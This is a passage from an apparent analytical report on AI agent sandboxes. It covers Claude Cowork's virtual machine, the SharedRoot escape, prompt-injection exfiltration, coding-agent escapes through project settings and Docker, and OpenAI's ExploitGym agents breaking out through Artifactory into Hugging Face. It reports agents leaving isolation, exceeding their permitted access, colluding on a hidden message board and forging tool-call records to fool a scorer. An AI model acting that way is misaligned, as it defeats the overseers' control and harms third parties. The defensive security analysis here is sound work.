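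Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers out of the guest. These are programs that offer tools to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They were hard to audit inside the guest, and guest updates tended to break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they needed to work with a database or another program on the user's computer.

Anthropic judged that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limited the files and network that Claude's code could use. That is right for code, but Claude's file tools now read and wrote the connected folders directly on the Mac, and its web tool fetched pages from there. A permission system in the Claude app limited these tools. If that system wrongly allows an action, the agent carries it out with the user's own rights, and there is no hypervisor to block it.

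The change is defensible because a narrow tool on the host may well be safer than a broad channel from the guest. A file tool accepts a location and some text, which gives a hostile program far less to work with than a whole Linux system. But Anthropic also holds that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself, and this change moved part of the containment from Apple's hypervisor to Anthropic's own code.

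The MCP servers exposed the host further, because a program running there can normally do whatever its user can do. Anthropic treated them like any other software a person chooses to install, as its desktop app already did, and let administrators decide which ones to allow. This works for a company with an IT department, but it is less convincing for a private subscriber, because Anthropic had built the virtual machine for people it didn't expect to judge technical risks.

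Some of Cowork's abilities never ran in the guest. Pluto Security notes that if the user installs an extension, Claude browses the web through the user's own copy of Chrome, with the user's cookies and logins. When Claude operates other programs by mouse and keyboard, it works on the Mac's real desktop. Anthropic tells users about both. So even when every protection worked, the virtual machine contained only part of what the agent could do.

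### Files that left through an approved address

Within days of Cowork's release, outsiders showed that files could leave a connected folder even without a fault in the virtual machine. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, credits the security company PromptArmor with the discovery. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, describes the vulnerability as an existing, unfixed problem with Claude that Cowork inherited.

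Cowork's egress filter had to allow the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use its models, because Cowork can't function without it. That address also accepts file uploads. If the user's folder contained a document with hidden instructions, the document could lead Claude to upload other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The filter allowed these uploads because the address was on its list. The attack required only that a user connect a folder containing the document and that the model obey the instructions. It didn't require guest root or a bug in the filter.

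This was a case of excess authority. A domain name identifies a server, but it doesn't limit what a request can make that server do or whose account the request can use. Anthropic concluded that it should treat each entry on its list as a grant of every function the domain offers, rather than treat the list as a filter on destinations.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so a request with someone else's key can no longer upload data to that person's account. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

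Anthropic couldn't easily have made this check on its own servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as those from any other customer. The attacker's key was valid, but its use from another person's guest was suspicious. Anthropic therefore put the proxy inside the guest, where the origin of a request is known.

Running the proxy inside the guest has a drawback. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a control there may not hold against code with root access to the guest. Pluto Security describes the proxy as running on the host, which would be safer, but Anthropic presumably knows better where its own proxy runs.

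The repair also covered only Anthropic's own address. For the other approved sites that Pluto Security examined, including GitHub and public libraries of software packages, the filter checked the domain name and passed on the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Anthropic's conclusion about domains applies to these sites too. Decrypting all traffic would cause practical problems because some programs refuse a connection when a proxy replaces the site's security certificate with its own.

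Better training makes this kind of attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. In May, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts to plant hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in one set of tests. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5% to 6%. That may be enough for an attacker who can leave documents in many people's folders. In its safety guidance, Anthropic says that isolation protects the computer but doesn't change what Claude can do through access the user has already given it.

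### SharedRoot

The January case exposed only the connected folder. On July 23, 2026, the security company Accomplish AI published a finding it called SharedRoot, which exposed almost everything else the user had on the Mac.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Дайте ИИ одну папку, и он заберёт весь ваш компьютер* that Cowork used virtio-fs to give the guest write access to the Mac's whole file system, not just the folder the user had picked. Inside the guest, only root could use this wider share, and coworkd opened the chosen folder to the agent's ordinary account.

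The guest's kernel was all that separated the agent from the rest of the disk, and it had an implementation flaw, CVE-2026-46331, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The flaw was in the part of Linux that manages network traffic, and it let an ordinary process become root. An agent that used it could read and change any file that the logged-in Mac user could, including keys for servers and cloud services. Anthropic had kept its own credentials in the keychain, but many programs leave theirs in ordinary files.

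In a test, the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent Claude a short message they had written themselves. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI said the agent then read and wrote files far outside that folder without requesting permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Neither Antipov nor The Next Web mentions an attack on a real user.

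In May, Anthropic said that nothing else on the host was visible, which was true for the agent's ordinary user account but false for guest root. The same description sorted Cowork's protections by whether they would survive guest root. The limit on files would not, because it depended on the guest's kernel, the layer that Anthropic had kept minimal on the expectation that stronger layers stood behind it. A reader of the description would naturally have assumed that the limit was one of the two protections that would survive.

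The developer Simon Willison had praised Anthropic's account when it came out, pointing out that sandboxes are hard to trust without detailed documentation. The account was unusually detailed, but it would still have given readers the wrong idea of what the guest could reach.

It is unclear why Anthropic shared the whole disk. One likely reason is convenience, since users can connect more folders mid-session, and coworkd can open any of them without a change on the host if the guest already has the disk. The design was certainly meant to share less. As late as October, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg described the virtual machine as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*.

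Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. Running the corrected kernel in the guest would have stopped this escape, but the whole disk would still have been shared, so another flaw of the same type could have exposed it. The discoveries of Copy Fail and Dirty Frag that spring suggest that such a flaw might be found soon.

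For a more lasting fix, Accomplish AI suggested either sharing only the chosen folders or making the wider share read-only. A read-only share would stop the agent from changing the user's files, but the agent could still read every key and private document on the disk. Sharing only the chosen folders would have fixed both problems, and Anthropic had said Cowork did this.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no separate fix. This was partly reasonable, because the kernel flaw was in Linux and had a patch, and by the time of publication the current version of Cowork ran its tasks in the cloud by default. But patching Linux doesn't change Anthropic's decision to share the whole disk.

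The classification also left local users with advice that few of them could follow. Techzine and The Next Web passed on the researchers' recommendations, which included turning off a feature of the guest's kernel and running coworkd with stricter settings. These changes require reconfiguring a Linux system inside a desktop app, which is unrealistic for people who can't be expected to judge a single command.

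### From the Mac to the cloud

Anthropic had announced on July 7, sixteen days before SharedRoot became public, that Cowork was coming to phones and the web and its sessions could run on Anthropic's servers. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that running on the servers would become the default, with local sessions still available. Anthropic presented the change as a convenience, since work would continue after the user closed the laptop. Rieseberg later added that people had disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed.

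Anthropic therefore didn't present the move as a fix. But Accomplish AI had told Anthropic about SharedRoot before publishing it, so the report may have influenced the timing.

The move to the cloud closed this escape route, whatever the motive for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session has its own temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The user's disk is not attached to the sandbox, so gaining root there would not give an agent access to it. The egress filter is also outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reconfigure it.

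The user's computer still has a channel to the agent, because Cowork would be of little use without files. When a cloud session needs a file, it sends a request to the Claude app on the user's computer, which checks the request against the user's permissions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says the app sends a copy of only the requested file, and only if the file is in a connected folder and the app is open. This resembles the small file service that one OpenShell user built to replace a shared folder. A mistake in the app's checks could still expose other files. But the checks now run on the user's computer, where someone who has taken over the sandbox cannot reach them, whereas in SharedRoot the decisive check ran in the guest.

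The drawback is that Anthropic's servers process every file Claude opens. A lawyer on an individual plan who ran Cowork locally to keep contracts on the computer can no longer start new tasks that way. Working with large files or many files may also be slower, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

How much choice people still have depends on their subscription:

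| Users | Position since October 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) | New tasks run in the cloud, with no local option. Tasks that the user started locally before that date stay on the computer until they are finished. |
| Team and Enterprise plans | Cloud is the default, but existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally. An organisation can turn cloud sessions off and keep local ones. |
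| Third-party deployments | Claude's code still runs in a sandbox virtual machine. |

Anthropic advises individual subscribers who want new tasks to stay on their computer to use Claude Code in the desktop app. This is odd advice for some of them, because Anthropic designed Claude Code for people who can read the commands they approve.

The group most clearly exposed to SharedRoot is therefore shrinking, but some of its members work at companies with valuable files. According to Anthropic's current overview of local sessions, the hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the host. The overview doesn't mention SharedRoot or specify how much of the host's disk the guest receives, so it's unclear whether Anthropic has since narrowed the share.

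### Standard parts and custom parts

In May, before SharedRoot became public, Anthropic advised other developers to be wary of custom components because its own had shown flaws, while the standard isolation tools had worked as intended.

SharedRoot partly supports this. Apple's hypervisor was not breached, and the agent never had to attack it. Virtio-fs also worked as built, carrying file requests to the part of the disk that Cowork had told it to share. Anthropic's decision about what to share caused the damage. But the guest's Linux kernel is also a standard part, and it failed at one of its oldest functions, keeping an ordinary user from becoming root.

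The January case is also a weaker example than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic says that its custom proxy failed, but also that the sandbox worked perfectly. The second description seems closer to the truth, because the proxy was designed to compare addresses with a list and did so correctly. A proxy that had been in use for twenty years would have let the same files out with the same list. The fix added more custom code, though Pluto Security found that Anthropic had built the fix around an existing open-source library.

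Two other flaws fit the advice better. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574*, Cowork for the Mac started its virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered the guest's system disk. An attacker who could already run programs as the Mac's user could gain lasting control of the guest and access to the folders shared with it. Versions after 1.2278.0 fix this. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that on Windows, the company Armadin found weaknesses in Cowork's control service that gave an attacker root in the guest and lifted its network limits. It also reports that Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host.

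Both flaws were in parts that Anthropic wrote. They matter less for containment because an attacker must already be on the host to exploit them, and an agent confined to the guest is not.

"Custom" can mean code that a company wrote or a choice that it made about how to use somebody else's code. Using established software reduces the risk from the company's own code but not from such choices. Kata's developers ran a standard file server with far too many rights, and Anthropic gave a standard file-sharing device access to far too much of the disk. Mistakes like these are in some ways easier to find than bugs, because a designer only has to assume that the agent already has guest root and list what it could reach through each channel. For Cowork on a Mac, that list would have included all of the user's files, even if nobody had yet found a flaw in the guest's kernel.

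## Project files and control sockets in coding agents

A coding agent writes into a folder that other programs on the same computer read all day, and some of those programs run commands they find there. A list of everything the agent could reach with guest root therefore wouldn't show what happens later to the files it was supposed to reach.

This makes a shared project folder a delayed channel. The agent stays within its limits and saves a file. Seconds or days later, an unconfined program on the host opens the file, treats it as the developer's own settings and runs whatever it specifies. A stronger hypervisor wouldn't prevent this misplaced trust in output, because the owner allowed the agent to write the file and the other program to read it.

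### Fewer prompts and a writable folder

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely, but the agent needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so even a careful user would have approved them. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and the fatigue appeared within weeks.

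Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The guest is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel restricts, with no virtual machine. They can read files and write inside the project folder, but have no network access by default. Claude rarely has to ask permission within those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

Much of that saving depends on a writable project folder. Changing files is most of a coding agent's job, so asking for approval of each change would bring the prompts back, and a read-only folder would leave the agent able only to give advice. Developers also want to see changes in their editor as they happen, so that they can test them or stop the agent. Office workers connect a folder to Cowork for similar reasons. Developers can do without a shared clipboard, but they would notice almost immediately if they lost the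 writable folder.

According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the built-in sandbox restricts only the commands Claude runs, while file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. A user can confine these too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that in any of these arrangements, an agent with write access to a project can still modify the project's code.

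### Pillar Security's seven findings

On July 20, 2026, the security company Pillar Security began publishing a series on coding agents that had crossed their boundaries. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises seven findings in four products: the AI code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

Many of the findings involve editor features that predate coding agents. An editor's Python extension looks for a project's copy of Python and runs it to get details about it. Another extension scans the folder for Git, the version control program. Project settings tell the editor how to build or test the code. Developers accepted these features when a colleague usually wrote the settings and somebody reviewed them.

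| Product | File or service involved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python program in the project's own environment | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hook settings | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Settings for the editor's automatic tasks | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox's rules left open | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity |
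| Codex | A Git command on a list of safe commands | Fixed, and OpenAI paid a reward for a high-severity bug |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker's control socket | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability |

The first four rows are clear cases of misplaced trust in output. The official records of the Cursor flaws support Pillar's account. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* confirms that an agent in Cursor's sandbox could replace the project's Python program, which Microsoft's Python extension then ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), which describes hooks that could run without the user's specific approval when the agent finished its turn. The delay before they ran might be only a few seconds.

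Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That slightly overstates the pattern. In the Codex case, the agent could skip approval because OpenAI's list identified commands by name only, regardless of options that changed what they did. In the second Antigravity case, the sandbox allowed anything its rules didn't forbid, and Google had not forbidden enough. This was a fault in the boundary itself, which counts against the idea that isolation fails mainly at the channels.

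Pillar sells software that tracks what happens to files agents write, so it benefits if customers see this as the central problem. But Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, researchers at another security company, Cymulate, had described the same pattern in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in April, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. Gemini CLI's container, for example, could write to the folder that held the user's main Gemini CLI settings and Google login token. A change to those settings would take effect the next time the user started Gemini CLI in any project, before the new sandbox was running. An agent doesn't need to change those settings to edit a project, so this was excess authority as well as misplaced trust. Kalendarov and colleagues reported the problem on January 7, 2026, and say that Google had neither fixed it nor given them a decision 90 days later.

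### The Docker socket

Docker is a program for building and running containers. Its engine runs in the background and takes commands from other programs through a local socket. On Linux, the engine normally runs as root and can give a container access to any folder on the host. Anyone who can use the socket can therefore gain access to the whole disk, even from an account with few rights.

Docker warns that only trusted users should control its engine, as AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) points out. In July 2026, the developer of AI-Jail, a tool for sandboxing agents, made Docker access optional and added an explicit warning.

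Developers have good reasons to give an agent the Docker socket. Many projects run their database or tests in containers, and an agent that can't start them can't check its own work. But the socket gives the agent far more authority than this requires. An agent that can start a small test database can also start a container with access to the host's files. There is no bug in Docker to patch, because the sandbox restricts the agent's own processes and the Docker engine is a separate process outside it.

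On a Mac, Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, runs its engine in a Linux virtual machine and uses virtio-fs to share the user's home folder with it. An agent that controls the engine can therefore access the user's files and, through them, run commands as that user, but it doesn't directly become root on the Mac. SharedRoot has much the same effect.

Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, demonstrated the problem in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on Macs. All three sandboxes blocked everything not expressly allowed, a stricter approach than Antigravity's. The attack required Docker Desktop to be running and the agent to have network access, which users had to turn on in Cursor and Codex. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), the attack on Cursor also required another Docker-related tool to be installed. Lisichkin thinks practically every Mac with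 one of these agents has Docker Desktop, but the number that met all the conditions must have been smaller.

Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to each vendor and got three different answers. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it in version 3.0.0. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't supposed to behave this way and paid him for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE number because, it said, Codex now blocks such sockets unless the user's settings allow them. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's overview lists the issue simply as fixed, which is accurate for Cursor but not for all three products.

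### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A dangerous settings file can also come with a project. Developers often download a stranger's code to review a proposed change, and coding agents usually ask the developer whether to trust a folder before working in it.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code's start-up code processed something from the project folder before the trust prompt appeared. In the most direct case, the project's settings contained a hook, and Claude Code ran it on the user's computer. The attacker only needed to get the developer to open the project. The attack didn't depend on the model following hidden instructions, so better training would not have prevented it.

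All three were implementation faults in which Claude Code did things in the wrong order. Anthropic fixed them by making it wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs the project's settings. VMware's 2008 shared-folder flaw also came from steps in the wrong order. Anthropic advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as they would be about a request from the internet.

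### What counts as a vulnerability

The repair makes the trust prompt more important. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI examined what happens after the user accepts that prompt. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub's Copilot start helper programs named in the project's settings once the user accepts a single prompt. In most cases "yes" is the default answer, so the user only has to press Enter.

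According to Adversa AI, Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model and called the behaviour intended. On this view, someone who trusts a folder has also agreed to its settings. This position is reasonable and long-standing. Programmers routinely run other people's code when they build a project, and a malicious project could do its damage then without an agent.

Anthropic's fixes are also consistent with this. The start-up flaws it fixed took effect before the user had agreed to anything. It also fixed a flaw that Kalendarov and colleagues had found, which let a sandboxed agent create a settings file that Claude Code would use at its next start. The user couldn't have agreed to that file, since it didn't exist when they trusted the folder.

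But the argument holds only if people understand the question. A developer who wants to look at a project may not realise that trusting it also starts programs. Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly because people stopped paying attention to prompts, which is a reason not to rely so heavily on another one. On a server that runs Claude Code automatically, there may be nobody to ask.

Google objected that the Antigravity findings were "difficult to exploit", because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project with hidden instructions. Pillar replied that developers routinely trust unfamiliar projects, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which also reported that Google had not patched either finding.

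Some evidence supports each side. Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to single attempts with hidden instructions favours Google, at least for well-defended models, and Cohen and colleagues report demonstrations but no attacks on real users. But deceiving the user may be easier than deceiving the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The exercise involved only one employee and one prompt, and no delayed settings file, but it shows that an attack that needs a person's help isn't necessarily difficult.

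Google has accepted at least one similar finding. CyberScoop reports that Google fixed an earlier Antigravity flaw in February 2026, less than two months after Pillar reported it, and paid a reward.

The vendors' argument is strongest for files that were in the folder when the user agreed to trust it, and much weaker for files the agent wrote afterwards, especially in a product whose sandbox is supposed to make close supervision unnecessary. Its strength is somewhere in between for the Docker socket, because a user who deliberately opens the socket has granted the agent authority, though probably without knowing how much.

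These disagreements also affect counts of failures. One finding applied to Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, but it received a CVE number only for Cursor. A researcher who relied on the public databases would conclude that only Cursor had the problem. QEMU's policy on CVE numbers creates a similar gap.

### Protected files, private copies and review

The obvious remedy is to let the agent edit the project but not the settings that can start programs. This blocks the known routes with little disruption, since agents seldom need to change those files. But it is hard to list every file that needs protection, as Cursor's flaws show. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that version 2.5 fixed a flaw that let an agent write to badly protected Git settings. Pillar later got past Cursor's rules because they were based on the usual location of Git's folder, and Git lets a project keep its data elsewhere.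 Version 3.0.0 fixed that. The Python flaw, which involved a program rather than a settings file, lasted until version 3.1.2.

Claude Code's rules had a different gap. On Linux, they blocked writes to a certain settings file only if it already existed when the sandbox started, and in most projects it didn't. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2, 16 days after Kalendarov and colleagues reported it.

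Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can confine all of Claude Code, now blocks writes to several kinds of sensitive file by default. On Macs it checks each write as it happens, so the protection also covers new folders. On Linux it makes its list of protected files at launch, searching only shallowly below the project's top folder. The list doesn't cover any project the agent later downloads or creates inside the first. Anthropic tells users to review the writable locations after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

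A list of forbidden files has the same weakness as Antigravity's list of forbidden system features, because someone has to think of every entry. Changing the programs that read the files would be more reliable. According to SecurityWeek, Adversa AI proposed that Claude Code accept its most sensitive permissions only from settings stored outside the project. An agent could then write any file in the project folder without granting itself those permissions. But teams keep settings in the project so that everyone gets them automatically, and each developer would have to set up some of them by hand. Cohen and colleagues suggest running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. That would have contained the Python flaw, but an editor's maker may have little control over extensions that other companies write.

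Giving the agent a private copy of the project, as OpenShell and one mode of Docker Sandboxes do, avoids the need to know which files are dangerous. It would have stopped the automatic attacks in the Cursor findings, because the Python and Git extensions on the host would have had nothing new to read. But the developer can no longer see the agent's work live.

It also only postpones the decision about trust. If the developer copies the whole folder back, the dangerous settings come with it. Transferring the changes through Git is safer, because Git doesn't transfer its own local settings and developers normally exclude Python environments from the repository. Hook and task settings can still get through if the team shares them in the repository.

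Review before import could catch those if the reviewer knows what they do, though a changed hook is easier to miss among three hundred files than among three. Review is even weaker in a live shared folder, because a host program may act on a file before anyone looks at it, and the usual list of changes leaves out files that Git ignores. Showing changes to hooks, tasks and similar settings separately, and asking the developer to approve each one, would help. Cohen and colleagues recommend something close to this, along with a record of whether a file came from the user, the original project or the agent. These requests would have to be rare, or developers would soon approve them as readily as the others.

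Even a perfect filter for settings would not cover the code itself, which has the developer's full rights when they run it on the host. Running the tests in the guest avoids this while the work is in progress. If the tests need containers, the guest can have its own Docker engine, so the agent never needs the host's socket.

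## Package downloads and domain filters at OpenAI and Vercel

To run a project's tests in the guest, an agent first needs the packages the project depends on, which usually come from the internet. The operator can have another program fetch them, or let the guest connect to a few approved sites and block the rest. OpenAI used the first method for its research agents. In July 2026, agents got through it to the internet and broke into another company's systems. The cloud company Vercel offers the second method, and in October a security startup reported a leak in it.

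### How OpenAI's agents got their packages

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a research environment in which each agent had its own container. Depending on the task, the agent might have a command line, Python, a browser or the ability to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, and some tasks allowed no internet access.

The containers requested packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network, instead of contacting public package sites. Artifactory downloads a package from the public site, keeps a copy, and uses that copy for later requests. Some agents could also read web pages through a second service called WebCache.

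Artifactory was more reliable than having every container depend on public sites. It also looked safer, since the agents needed to connect to only one internal service instead of many outside ones, and OpenAI could monitor and restrict its traffic.

But Artifactory, a shared service, needed internet access to work. An agent that could control where Artifactory sent its requests could use it as an indirect path to the internet, even if the agent's own connection stayed blocked.

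The agents that found this path in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Designers usually have to imagine a hostile guest, but OpenAI had put agents skilled at hacking in its containers and told them to hack software other than Artifactory.

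### From the first note to the shutdown

The company attacked was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These are the main events in OpenAI's account, with dates in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | During training, an agent whose task needed files it couldn't reach tried to get to the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file there. |
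| May 12–13 | An agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed notes and forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
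| July 4–6 | The agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Staff discovered the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter rules. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again and set up a new message board in it. |
| July 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. |
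| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. |
| July 19 | Agents took over a computer that ran Artifactory and reached other OpenAI systems. After another alert, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the research containers off from Artifactory. |

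At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers that process datasets, gained root on at least one computer and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

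OpenAI admitted its models' involvement on July 21 and named Artifactory a week later. Until then, according to Forlini, the public knew only that the agents had used some kind of package service. A week is a long time for other companies with a similar service to wait for a fairly important detail.

The agents also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack. The application accepted requests from anyone. The agents gained root inside the customer's container, but Modal says its own isolation held.

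### The block on direct traffic

On July 9 an agent gained root access to the virtual machine running its container. Later that night a second agent did the same and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, as intended. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

Other agents had reached the internet the day before the container failed, so its failure wasn't what let the agents out. OpenAI records no escape into the virtual machine before July 9 and doesn't report that any agent broke through a hypervisor.

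This is strong evidence that channels are the weak point, if Artifactory counts as part of a channel. Artifactory ran on other computers, and the network link to it carried only traffic that OpenAI permitted, but it seems right to include it because OpenAI gave the agents that link so that they could use Artifactory. Hugging Face's servers shouldn't count, because including them would make the claim true by definition.

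### More authority than a download needs

Installing a package requires an agent to ask for it and receive it. OpenAI's set-up allowed a good deal more than that.

Many of the research containers shared Artifactory credentials. Agents used these to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. In the June break-in, agents again started with the shared credentials and turned ordinary access into administrator rights. Giving each container its own credentials, with fewer rights, would have made it easier to see which agent was doing what and to shut out one agent without interrupting the others.

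Agents could also leave messages in Artifactory. In its July repair, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs and limited the kinds of request agents could make, but agents still found another place to leave messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. In their understanding, JFrog didn't design Artifactory to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see what others were downloading even before anyone left a message.

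This kind of excess authority is hard to remove. A package cache saves work by keeping what one user requested and giving it to the next, so some information passes between users even when the cache works correctly. OpenAI could have prevented that by giving each agent its own copy of the service, but it would have had to run many copies.

The third excess was that Artifactory could reach the internet, which its users weren't supposed to be able to do. WebCache had a similar problem. In May, agents with access to it found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI had provided WebCache to let agents get content from the internet under central controls, but evidently it also passed on requests that changed things on other people's sites.

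### Faults in the package service

Excess authority doesn't explain everything, because Artifactory was supposed to limit where it sent requests and who could administer it. Those limits failed through ordinary implementation faults:

| Part of Artifactory | Kind of fault | Needed beforehand | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching from other sites | Sent requests to destinations it should have refused | Access to Artifactory | Agents reached the internet |
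| Renewing login tokens | Accepted a forged token | The shared credentials | Agents became administrators |
| Storing container images | Could save an outsider's image under a trusted name | Access to Artifactory and outside storage | An agent replaced a trusted image, but OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it |
| Handling Ruby packages | Processed package data before checking that it was safe | Access to Artifactory and outside storage | Agents ran code in Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign login tokens |

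OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches. Until the patches were ready, OpenAI could only block the parts of Artifactory it knew to be vulnerable, restrict access to it or turn it off.

The July 5–6 repair blocked the token fault, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, a different fault let agents out. Similarly, the first repair to VMware's shared folders fixed one mistake and left another in the same code. Artifactory handles packages for several programming languages as well as container images, so it had many more places for a mistake than Firecracker's network card and disk.

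The number of agents probably mattered too. Wijk and colleagues say the July experiments launched tens of thousands of them. If each agent has even a small chance of finding a fault, at least one is likely to find it, and one success was enough because agents could share it on the message board.

### Weaknesses in the hosts

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators name the fault that let agents out of their containers on July 9. It led to more than the failed attempt at a direct connection. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents also learned to replace part of the system that carried out their tool calls, so the record could show one command when the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

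All the false entries found were small tests and were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But a record that the guest can alter is another, potentially serious case of misplaced trust in output, because operators depend on such records to find out what went wrong.

The second weakness was a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel of a computer that ran Artifactory. On July 19 agents used it to leave Artifactory's container and gain root on the machine. From there they reached OpenAI's cloud systems. They also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says these events played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

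The kernel flaws count against the idea that only channels matter, because a fully patched kernel would have stopped that escape. But the agents first had to get into Artifactory, much as attackers on VMware's servers needed a faulty channel before they could use the flaw in the sandbox behind it.

Some of the July 19 agents, which used a different research model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to make themselves administrators again. Shared storage like this defeats the time limit that Trail of Bits recommends for each guest.

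### Warnings that didn't stop the runs

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop this before July 8. A team saw forbidden internet access in May. In June, staff investigating an alert learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and two days later the evaluations were running again.

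The June decision is a little easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test. Signs of hacking were normal, and an alert may have looked like part of the test. But the staff had already traced the activity to a service outside the test, and the run continued for another week.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the July outage. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Apparently no one had decided who could stop an evaluation and on what evidence, and no change to a container or firewall would have fixed that.

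The delay also affected the agents. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. When it reviewed that training, it found cases in which agents earned rewards for probing their surroundings or cheating, which made them more likely to do so again. Unlike a typical guest in a virtual machine, an agent trained in an environment with an open channel can learn how to escape, so closing the channel afterwards doesn't undo all of the damage.

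### What the agents wanted

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

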